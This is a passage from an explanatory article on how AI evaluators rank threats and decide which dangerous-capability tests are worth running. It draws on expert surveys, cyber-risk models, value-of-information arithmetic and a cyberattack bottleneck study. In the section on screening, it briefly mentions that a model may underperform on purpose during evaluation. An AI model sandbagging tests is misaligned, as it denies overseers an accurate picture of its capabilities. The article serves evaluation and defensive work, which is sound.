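| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks meet the threshold, so it does little to help an evaluator who can test for only two. The severity scores are no better at separating the top five risks, which fall within 0.05 points of each other. The scores also don't measure expected harm, because each step up the scale covers losses roughly a hundred times larger, or more at the top, but the average counts every step equally.

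The chance of catastrophe is a better guide. By the scale's definitions, a 12.8% chance of losing at least $100 billion adds at least $12.8 billion to the expected loss from false information. The lower levels together add at most about $8.7 billion, because "severe" stops at $10 billion. Even for this risk, which has the smallest chance of catastrophe in the table, the top level adds more to the expected loss than all the lower levels combined.

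The five intervals for that chance all overlap, but risks with overlapping intervals can still differ. A rough calculation suggests that the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is too large to be explained by which experts happened to take part. The gaps among the other four could be explained that way. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they would be just as narrow if everyone in the field were wrong in the same direction.

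The whole panel may have exaggerated the risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, that people worried about AI may have been keener to join, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good generalist forecasters do. If everyone exaggerated every risk fivefold, the ranking would stay the same. However, different people rated different risks, and each group may exaggerate its own subject by a different amount. With pragmatic efforts, environmental harm came out level with weapons and cyberattacks, at 12%, but the smallest group in the study rated environmental harm, while a group more than twice as large rated weapons and cyberattacks.

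The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. When all the experts could pick any three risks as their top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it had ranked twentieth by severity.

The categories are a bigger problem for an evaluator than the statistics. "Dangerous capabilities" covers eight of the nine items on the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, so knowing that it ranks first doesn't help anyone choose among them. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines bioweapons, autonomous weapons and malware. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation depend mostly on companies and governments, so no capability evaluation could measure them directly.

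The survey is decent evidence that many specialists consider weapons, cyberattacks and other dangerous capabilities serious enough to test for, but it doesn't help evaluators decide whether to work on viruses or power grids first.

### Building the estimate from steps

An expert who gives a single probability for "a catastrophic AI-assisted attack" is combining many guesses, and nobody else can see which ones most affect the estimate. Risk modelling separates these guesses. Touzet and colleagues define it as building a scenario, which for misuse is a threat model, and then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. They object that most published attempts to quantify AI risk stop at measuring capabilities, which are only inputs to a risk model.

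The simplest tool is the event tree, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as working forward from an initiating event through a series of successes and failures. Take the burglar with the chatbot. Suppose that 1,000 beginners each attempt two burglaries a year. They find an empty house 90% of the time, open the lock 10% of the time, and get away with the jewellery 80% of the time:

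$$2{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 144 \text{ thefts}.$$

If the chatbot raises the success rate at the lock to 40%, there are 576 thefts. At $3,000 per theft, the chatbot adds about $1.3 million a year in losses. If it helped only with finding empty houses, and did so perfectly, it would add 16 thefts and $48,000 in losses. The tree also makes it easier to see what has been left out, such as the chance that a helpful chatbot would tempt more people to become burglars.

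Multiplying average probabilities goes wrong when the steps share a cause. Suppose that an attack has two steps, that half of all attackers have a good model, and that the model raises success at each step from 20% to 80%. The average success rate is 50% at each step, so simple multiplication gives 25% for the whole attack. The true figure is

$$0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 34\%,$$

because the attackers who do well at one step are usually the ones who do well at the other. A Bayesian network deals with this. It is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity has its own probabilities, and arrows show which other quantities those probabilities depend on. Here, arrows would run from "has a good model" to both steps.

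*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine networks of this kind for cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The networks were built using the procedure in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each network combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated these quantities first for attackers with no useful AI, then with the best AI of October 2025, and then with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

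The model of ransomware attacks on small companies shows what goes into such an estimate. The model's baseline, without AI, is about ten criminal groups each making about 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has eight steps, from breaking in to copying out the victim's data. The first step has a 60% chance of success, the second 50%, and the rest between 65% and 90%. Multiplying the most likely values gives each attempt about an 8% chance of success, or roughly 160 data thefts a year across all the groups.

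The estimate of ten groups depends on several assumptions. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that someone else supplies. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, and that 40% of those targeted companies of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the remaining groups both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of these groups broke in through software vulnerabilities. Their sources were unclear about the share that encrypt and steal. In one, about 40% of attacks involved a second form of extortion, while in others more than 80% or even 90% of cases involved data theft. Choosing 90% would have more than doubled the number of groups and the expected harm. A factor of two was enough to eliminate threat A's lead over threat B.

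Readers can at least find that assumption and dispute it, which is the main appeal of the method. They could not have seen it in a survey answer.

Modeled expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. None of the four quantities accounted for the increase in every scenario, so a benchmark that measures only whether an attack succeeds would miss the effect of more attackers or bigger targets.

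The comparison between scenarios is less reliable than it looks because human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the human and model probabilities were mostly similar, but the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher.

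In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the language model's estimates implied that AI made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's prediction that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the ones it started with. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to prioritise. That seems a little generous, because the narrowing is an artefact of the estimating method and may have put espionage at the bottom of the ranking.

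Evaluators may learn more from a gap in the study's inputs than from any of its outputs. Neither benchmark measures social engineering, so the estimates for phishing, where AI seemed to help most, had to be extrapolated from tests of hacking. A social engineering test would be a reasonable one to build next. The AI levels also need updating. The best systems in the study solved 55% of one benchmark and 12.5% of the other, and the models that beat AISI's hardest cyber range in 2026 are presumably much closer to the hypothetical level.

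### Risk matrices can reverse the order

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid that plots bands of likelihood against bands of severity. The British government's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

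Suppose a risk grid defines "likely" as a yearly probability above 50% and "major" as more than 5,000 deaths. Threat C has a 45% chance of killing 4,500 people, so it is unlikely and minor, and lands in the lowest box. Threat D has a 55% chance of killing 1,000, so it is likely and minor, one box higher. An evaluator who worked down the grid would test for D first, even though C has 2,025 expected deaths and D has 550.

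Cox also showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than a tenth. When severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. AI threats seem to fit that pattern, ranging from common, milder harms such as fraud to rare, severe ones such as engineered pandemics.

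More bands help, but if each band covers a factor of ten in probability or deaths, two threats in the same box can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected deaths.

A guess of "45%, give or take 20 points" includes information that "unlikely" leaves out, and is as easy to write down. Defenders of matrices have a point that precise-looking numbers don't make the guesses behind them any better. A matrix is fine for a first pass that separates obviously trivial threats from the rest. To rank the remaining threats, an evaluator should multiply the rough numbers and show the ranges.

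### Attackers respond to defences

Attackers might switch targets when one becomes better defended, whereas earthquakes don't move to a different city because the first one reinforced its buildings. Suppose criminals make one attack a year, on either a bank or a hospital network, and a successful attack on either costs $100 million. Attacks on the bank succeed 60% of the time, and attacks on the hospital network succeed 50% of the time. Nine in ten past attacks were on the bank. The defender can reduce the two success rates by a total of 50 percentage points, divided between them however it chooses.

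| Defence | Success rate at bank / hospitals | Expected loss if past habits continue | Expected loss if attackers pick the best target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% / 50% | $59 million | $60 million |
| Everything on the bank | 10% / 50% | $14 million | $50 million |
| Divided to equalise | 30% / 30% | $30 million | $30 million |

An analyst who treats the nine-in-ten pattern as fixed will recommend putting all the effort into the bank. If the attackers then switch to the hospitals, the expected loss is more than three times the forecast, and dividing the effort would have been better. The analyst has minimised $\sum_i q_i p_i H_i$, where $q_i$ is the historical share of attacks on target $i$ and $p_i$ is the chance that one succeeds. But if attackers choose the target where they expect to do the most damage, the expected loss is $\max_i p_i H_i$.

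The US National Research Council raised this problem in its 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. The department had used event trees in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use. The review committee objected that intelligent people make these choices and respond to defences, and it advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment in that form. Gerald Brown and Cox went further in their 2011 paper, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, pointing out that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead a defender because the attacker acts on information they don't have, such as whether his group includes a virologist.

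AI safeguards can change how threats rank. If a developer tests thoroughly for help with viruses and then blocks it, someone who wants to cause mass casualties may ask about toxins instead, or use another company's model. Viruses then become a lower priority, partly because the evaluation worked, and the substitutes become a higher one. A developer that publishes exactly what it tests for also gives attackers some idea of which harmful uses it may not have blocked.

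Past frequencies still have some value, because the objection is most serious for rare, carefully planned attacks, where the outcome can depend on one person's choice. Large criminal markets behave more regularly. The ransomware affiliates that Murray and colleagues modelled are opportunists who will attack almost any small company with the right vulnerability. But these markets also adapt. After the police disrupted LockBit, then the most active ransomware operation, in early 2024, the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out adaptation by both attackers and defenders.

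Evaluators can account for the attacker's choices by asking, for each threat, what the same attacker would do next if a safeguard blocked that route, and by running at least a quick test of the substitute. They then need to recalculate the ranking whenever a developer adds a major safeguard, but ranking is still worthwhile despite the extra work.

### Rare extremes can take over the sum

Expected harm gives a tiny chance of an enormous disaster a lot of weight. Consider an invented threat with four possible outcomes:

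| Deaths | Yearly probability due to the model | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 100,000 |

The last row supplies 90% of the total. If its probability were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the total would fall from about 111,000 to about 21,000. Nobody has data that could distinguish between those probabilities for an event that has never happened, so the estimate depends mainly on its least reliable number. People can also move a threat to the top of the ranking by imagining a bad enough outcome for it.

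The human estimates for the ransomware model already follow this pattern somewhat. The average of the experts' combined distribution for yearly losses with AI assistance was above the middle half of the distribution, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Murray and colleagues suspect that real damage per attack is skewed this way too. They suggest modelling the extremes separately, and say decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

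The ranking should still include extreme outcomes, because they are the reason people run these evaluations and can make the order more robust. If one in ten of the epidemics in threat A killed 10 million people and the rest killed 100,000, the average would be 1.09 million deaths, and A would add about 13,000 expected deaths a year. Tripling the severity of threat B would no longer come close to reversing the order.

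A sensible compromise is to rank the threats twice, once with all outcomes included and once with harm capped at, for example, a million deaths. Threats near the top of both lists are easy choices to evaluate first. If a threat ranks at the top only because of its most extreme outcome, evaluators should identify a credible pathway to that outcome, as the Frontier Model Forum's criteria already require, before running an expensive test.

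Other industries don't rely entirely on the sum either. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. Evaluators can't guarantee that a language model meets such a requirement, but they can set a minimum level of testing for any threat with a credible path to mass casualties, wherever it ranks. The six-person team's planned question sets already provide that minimum, so the team only needs the ranking to choose which threat gets the agent tasks.

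## What a test result is worth

A team that ranks threats by expected harm would use those agent tasks to test the worst threat on its list. If the developer has already decided to block that use of its model whatever the tasks show, the team would spend two person-weeks on a result that changes nothing. It would then do more good by testing a lesser threat on which the developer is still undecided.

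The two cases differ in their *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out if someone runs a test first. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) set out the mathematics, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) used the idea to work out what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn a rival's bid in advance.

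Suppose the decision-maker has to choose an action $a$, such as adding a safeguard or doing nothing, and $L(a)$ is the total loss that follows, including the cost of the action. A test gives a result $x$. Its value is

$$V = \min_a E[L(a)] - E_x\Big[\min_a E[L(a)\mid x]\Big].$$

The first term is the expected loss from the best action without the test. The second is the expected loss when the decision-maker chooses the best action after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, interprets $V$ as the most the decision-maker should be willing to pay for the test. If the same action is best after every result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing.

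### Three invented threats

The three threats in this example are invented and unrelated to the lettered threats in the previous section. No safeguard exists for threat C. For each of the other two, the developer can add a safeguard that costs 10 and removes 80% of the loss. The units could be millions of dollars.

| Threat | Chance that the model has the capability | Loss if it does | Expected harm | Value of a perfect test | Value of an imperfect test |
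| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 100 | 95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 40 | 12 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| C | 50% | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

For A, doing nothing has an expected loss of 95. Adding the safeguard reduces the total to $10 + 0.2 \times 95 = 29$, so the developer should add it. A perfect test has a 5% chance of showing that the safeguard is unnecessary, which would save its cost of 10, so the test is worth $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$.

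For B, the expected loss is 12 if the developer does nothing and $10 + 0.2 \times 12 = 12.4$ with the safeguard, so doing nothing is slightly better. But a perfect test would reveal the capability 30% of the time, and the safeguard would then cut the loss from 40 to 18. The test is therefore worth $0.3 \times 22 = 6.6$. For C, the expected loss is 40 with or without a test.

So the threat with the least expected harm is the best one to test, and the worst threat is hardly worth testing at all.

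The value of a perfect test is an upper limit on the value of a real one, which can be much lower. In an example that Ponssard takes from Raiffa and Schlaifer, an experiment is worth 25.25 where perfect information would be worth 70. The last column of the table uses a test with 80% *sensitivity* (it detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it) and 90% *specificity* (it clears 90% of the models that don't).

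With B, there is a 24% chance of a correct alarm, which saves 22, and a 7% chance of a false alarm, which wastes 10 on an unnecessary safeguard. The test is worth $0.24 \times 22 - 0.07 \times 10$, or about 4.6. With A, a negative result would still leave an 81% chance that the model has the capability. The developer should keep the safeguard after either result, so the test has no value.

Funders of medical research face the same choice. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, report that funders mostly set priorities by expert consensus, and that the more objective measures include the burden of disease, which is medicine's closest equivalent to expected harm. Minelli and Baio would prefer funders to estimate how much each study could improve decisions. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*,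 tried a similar approach with nine proposed cancer trials. They presented estimates of each trial's value to the 12 committee members who decide which proposals go forward for funding.

### Where a result can change the decision

The safeguard is worth adding when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If it costs $c$ and removes a share $r$ of a loss $L$, that happens when the chance of the capability is above

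$$p^* = \frac{c}{rL}.$$

The tipping point is 12.5% for A and about 31% for B. B's chance of 30% is very close to its tipping point, which is why testing B helps so much. A's chance is so far above its tipping point that only an extremely reliable negative result could matter.

Doctors have reasoned this way since the 1970s, when Pauker and Kassirer described a threshold for treating a patient. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to HIV-positive Ugandans with symptoms of tuberculosis and a negative sputum smear, about 17% of whom had the disease. The paper uses a treatment threshold of 12%, calculated for Rwanda, so a doctor with no further test should treat. A molecular test called Xpert detects 61% of cases in such patients, with 99% specificity. A negative result would lower a patient's chance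 of having the disease from 17% to about 7.5%, and the doctor could withhold treatment. If the chance were already 40% because of other signs, a negative result would lower it only to about 21%, still above the threshold, so the doctor should treat without testing.

So there is a range of starting probabilities in which a test is useful. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives both ends of the range from the treatment threshold and the test's accuracy. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, and with the test itself free, the range is

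$$\frac{1-t}{s}\cdot\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} < \frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{t}{1-s}\cdot\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}.$$

The 80%/90% test is useful for A only if the starting chance is between about 2% and 39%, and for B only if it is between about 5% and 67%.

Evaluators shouldn't always test whatever they are most unsure about. Threat C has a 50% chance, the most uncertain case, yet testing for it is worth nothing. Even for a threat as large as A, a perfect test would be worth more if the chance were 12.5% (8.75) than if it were 50% (5). *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), which discusses software agents deciding whether to diagnose a broken plan, makes the general point that diagnosis has value only if the truth might lie on either side of the threshold for acting, and that total uncertainty doesn't measure this.

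### Which errors matter

The developer's default determines what kind of accuracy the test needs. For B the default is to do nothing, so only a positive result can change the decision, and false alarms might make that result untrustworthy. The test would still be worth 2.6 if it detected the capability only half the time. For A the default is to add the safeguard, so only a negative result can change the decision. With specificity still at 90%, sensitivity would have to exceed 99.3% before a negative result could justify dropping the safeguard.

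Evaluations of language models are unlikely to reach 99.3% sensitivity. A model may fail a test for a capability it has because the evaluator prompted it badly or gave it too few attempts. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), arguments that a system is safe often rely on the premise that a model which doesn't show a capability in evaluations probably can't cause harm with it. That premise assumes high sensitivity, which needs its own evidence.

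Sensitivity can also vary with how dangerous the model is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. A weak set of tests that covered the whole scale evenly had just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. When the tests covered almost nothing above 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder ones, the chance rose to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but an evaluator who quotes one sensitivity figure for a set of tests should say what level of capability it applies to.

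A test that can give convincing positive results is therefore particularly useful where the developer doesn't yet plan to act. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked for such tests in a 2025 call for proposals, saying that benchmarks should be able to show that serious risks are present, not just rule them out. Where the developer can easily add a safeguard against a probable and severe harm, it may do better to add it without first settling how accurate the test is. Developers have sometimes adopted safeguards before tests were conclusive, which is the better choice for A according to the arithmetic.

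### Having a response, and having it in time

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of the result for threat C. If a company can't repair its AI agent in response to an evaluation, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the evaluation has no value and the company loses what it paid. If the company can make only one of two possible repairs, finding out which fault is worse is worth the difference between the two. An AI developer with time to build only one safeguard before release is in much the same position, so the evaluator should ask what the developer has the staff to fix as well as what it is willing to fix.

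Sometimes the right response depends on the results of two tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) considers a model with and without its safeguards. If the model has a dangerous capability but consistently refuses dangerous requests, the developer may be able to release it with restrictions. Release may also be reasonable if the model complies but lacks the capability. If it has the capability and complies, it needs stronger safeguards. An evaluator who calculates the value of each test separately can therefore misjudge the value of the pair.

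The result also has to arrive in time to affect a decision. Suppose B's losses and the cost of its safeguard accrue evenly over the year in which people use the model. A result that arrives three months after release can't affect the first quarter of that year, so its value falls from 4.6 to 3.4. If a new model replaces this one after six months, the same delay halves the result's value.

Regulators of chemicals have studied this trade-off in more detail. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, compared two hypothetical toxicity tests, a rough one that takes a year and costs $5,000 and a precise one that takes five years and costs $5 million. In one scenario, for a regulator that restricts a chemical only once it is confident that the risk is too high, the values were:

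| Test | Value if the result were immediate | Value after the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rough, one year | $31.4 billion | $28.9 billion |
| Precise, five years | $36.7 billion | $23.1 billion |

The precise test was better than the rough one only when the delay was ignored. In two other scenarios, where the regulator knew more about the chemical's toxicity at the start, the precise test was better even with the delay, although the rough one still returned more per dollar. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since applied the method to its own work. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares an assessment based on a five-day animal study with one based on a two-year rodent study, and the shorter one was better in most of the scenarios. EPA developed the shorter assessment, so it had some stake in the result.

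AI models change much faster than chemicals, so delay probably matters more for AI. Rapid change also makes existing test results go out of date sooner. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, and estimated that after about five weeks the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen from any update. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from a handful of sudden shifts at one company.

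### Ranking under a budget

An evaluator can rank the tests by dividing each one's value by the staff time it needs. If the test for B takes two person-weeks, it is worth 2.3 per person-week. Suppose there is also a threat D, with a 20% chance of a loss of 60 and the same safeguard available. Its expected harm is 12, the same as B's. An equally accurate test for D is worth 5.3 but takes three person-weeks, so it is worth 1.8 per person-week. The evaluator should test for B first, then for D if there is time, and skip A and C.

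The ratio can mislead when little time is available, because a test has to be run in full to be useful. With exactly three person-weeks, the evaluator should test for D and gain 5.3, since testing for B would gain only 4.6 and leave a week unused. The six-person team has 2.5 person-weeks left after its question sets, so it only has time to test for B.

The calculation should also include other teams' results. If another team has already run an equally good test for B and found nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls from 30% to about 9%. A second test whose errors are independent of the first's would then be worth only about 0.6.

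Cheaper tests let the evaluator cover more threats. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* found that making toxicity tests five times cheaper consistently gave five times the benefit, because a programme on a fixed budget could test more chemicals. Hagiwara and colleagues describe a classic analysis which found that lifetime cancer studies in rodents, an established test, weren't worth their cost for most chemicals.

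### The numbers are guesses

Nobody knows that the chance of a capability is 30%, or that a safeguard removes 80% of the loss. Since the value depends on where the guess lies relative to a threshold, a small error might seem enough to ruin the ranking. The way to find out is to vary each guess and see what happens. This is the value of the 80%/90% test for A and B under different starting chances:

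| Chance that the model has the capability | Value for A | Value for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Two analysts who put A's chance at 60% and 95% should still agree that this test for A is worthless. If B's chance really is 30%, B stays ahead of A unless A's chance is between about 10% and 19%. So the order of A and B is fairly robust to errors in the probabilities. The value of the test for B is more sensitive to errors in the safeguard's cost. If the safeguard cost 5 or 20 instead of 10, the test for B would be worth about 1.5, because the right decision would be clearer without the test. An hour of asking the developer what the safeguard costs may improve the ranking more than a week of refining the probabilities.

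Disagreement between the evaluator and the developer matters more than either one's uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator is right that A's chance is 95%, but the developer thinks it is 5% and so plans to do nothing. A positive result would raise the developer's estimate to about 30%, well above the 12.5% threshold, and the developer would add the safeguard. By the evaluator's estimate, the test for A is now worth 53, more than ten times as much as the test for B. If the developer had started at 1%, a positive result would raise its estimate only to about 7%, and it would still do nothing.

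This seems to me the most important qualification to the whole approach, because developers and outside evaluators often disagree about exactly the worst threats.

The most serious threat can still be the best one to test if the people who control the safeguard aren't yet convinced.

### Developers who don't act

A test is also worth less if the developer may ignore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other priorities may override even an accurate result. Bova and colleagues describe how, close to a deadline, staff can dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer will act on a positive result for B, the test is worth 2.3 instead of 4.6. An evaluator can discount the test for every threat in this way, which may well change the order.

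A misused test result can be worse than no result. The formula assumes that people respond to results as well as possible. When they don't, it gives only an upper bound on the benefit, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes. If the developer treated a negative result for A as an all-clear and dropped the safeguard, the expected loss would rise from 29 to about 42. An evaluator who suspects this will happen has a good reason not to run the test.

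The best remedy is to agree on how to respond to each possible result before anyone sees one. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to first identify the decision that depends on the test, and to set the threshold while designing the test, when a disagreement does much less damage. Medical panels do something similar. *Application of GRADE* describes a guideline panel whose members stated the probabilities at which they would start treatment or stop testing, and used them to work out how accurate a test had to be.

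AI developers can set a threshold and promise a response if it is crossed, which is known as an if-then commitment. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Open Philanthropy cites if-then commitments as an example of an approach that people with very different expectations about AI can accept. But these promises are voluntary, and Bova and colleagues note that breaking them has no explicit consequences. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that developers of sufficiently capable or widely used systems should have to bind themselves to an independent evaluator's recommendations.

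Even if the developer makes no binding promise, it is useful for the evaluator to ask which result would change its plans. If the developer can't name one, the evaluator has learned in one meeting that the test is probably not worth running for this decision.

### Benefits beyond the decision

A test can be valuable beyond one release. An evaluator who builds a test for B also learns how to build the next one. If the chance of a capability is 2% today but might be 30% in next year's model, a test that takes a year to build is worth starting now, even though it would be useless on the current model. The formula can account for this later value if the evaluator adds up the test's value over all the models it is likely to be used on.

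Public knowledge counts too, because the developer isn't the only one making decisions. A published result might lead a hospital to improve its network security or a government to change a law. Deterrence is harder to include. A developer that expects outsiders to test for a capability has a reason to deal with it first, and the test may then find nothing because deterrence worked. That effect is hard to measure. The interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied became more reliable during five months of evaluation, but they don't credit the evaluation with the improvement because they had no unevaluated agent for comparison.

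Benefits this vague could justify any test somebody already wants to run. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) has a sensible rule for companies considering AI projects, which is not to recommend a pilot that costs more than its information is worth unless someone has stated an independent reason for it. An evaluator could follow the same rule and write down "we are running this to develop the method" before starting, so that colleagues can later check whether the method improved.

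Threat C scored zero because the example allowed no response, but in practice somebody might develop a safeguard if they knew they needed one. Suppose the safeguard would cost 30 and halve the loss of 80. At a 50% chance, it would prevent an expected loss of 20, which is too little to justify developing it. After a positive result from the 80%/90% test, the chance would rise to 89% and the expected loss prevented to about 36, so developing it would make sense. The test would therefore be worth 2.5, which puts C ahead of A but still behind B.

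A developer can also delay a release or limit it to vetted users, so before release, few threats have no possible response. Such threats are more common once anyone can download the model. Before scoring a threat zero, an evaluator should therefore ask who else could respond, including people who would have to invent the response first.

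## Easy tests, hard tests and early signs within one threat

An evaluator that has chosen a threat still has to decide how hard its tests should be. If the six-person team picks hacking and writes only easy tasks, every new model will pass and the team won't learn how much more each one could do. If it writes only very hard tasks, every model will fail until one passes without warning.

### Using cheap tests to decide on costly ones

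The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment that developers use.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently does worse on biology questions, it is probably no more dangerous in biology. Most of the tests are automated, so the assessment takes only days.

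A *bottleneck assessment* tests whether a model can help people get past a threat's bottlenecks, such as the lock in the burglary example. It can take from a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is close to a threshold.

A *threat simulation assessment*, such as an uplift trial or a realistic cyber range, acts out a large part of the threat from end to end. These assessments take so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically, to learn about the risk from current models in general, rather than for every release.

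A developer can start with the assessment that takes the fewest resources and stop as soon as one clears the model. The comparison clears the model if it is weaker than a safe model, the bottleneck tests clear it if an important barrier remains, and the simulation clears it if people with the model do little better than people without it. Real assessments are less orderly than this, and developers sometimes run several kinds at once.

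Screening saves work but misses some dangerous models. Suppose that one model in five has a dangerous capability, that a full test takes five person-weeks and detects 80% of those models, and that a screen takes half a person-week. If the two make independent errors, the results are:

| Policy | Chance of running the full test | Average person-weeks per model | Share of dangerous models detected |
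| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No screen | 100% | 5 | 80% |
| Loose screen: flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of the others | 43% | 2.65 | 76% |
| Strict screen: flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of the others | 16% | 1.3 | 48% |

The loose screen nearly halves the work and lowers detection by only four percentage points. The strict one saves another 1.35 person-weeks but lowers detection by a further 28 points. A screen should therefore usually be loose. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may deliberately send too many models on for further testing, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

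It also helps to decide in advance what will trigger the full test. A modest benchmark gain could be important if a model is close to a threshold, but it matters little if the model is far below it. For hacking, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting thresholds can be difficult. Some developers also set a time limit, after which they run the full test whatever the screen shows. A new kind of ability, such as helping with laboratory work from video, can justify a full test even if the model's general scores are low. A surprisingly low score can also justify one, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

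If a model could skip a full test whenever it was close to its immediate predecessor, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without ever triggering a test. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) avoids this by comparing a new version with the last one that had a full assessment.

### Finding the bottlenecks in a cyberattack

A bottleneck assessment is only as good as the choice of bottlenecks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind chose its bottlenecks by studying real attacks.

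The researchers first picked seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, that were common, severe and likely to become easier with AI. They drew on records that included Google threat analysts' catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the expensive stages. Ten offensive security experts at Google each considered two famous attacks, from a set of 13 that included WannaCry and SolarWinds, and estimated the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each of seven standard stages. They assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

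| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to break in) | 4 | 10% |
| Installation (gaining a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6% |
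| Actions on objectives (such as stealing the data) | 5 | 18% |

They then obtained 50 hacking challenges that each tested at least one bottleneck skill. The challenges came from a private collection, so the answers were unlikely to be in models' training data. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at staying hidden, 30% at developing malware, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities.

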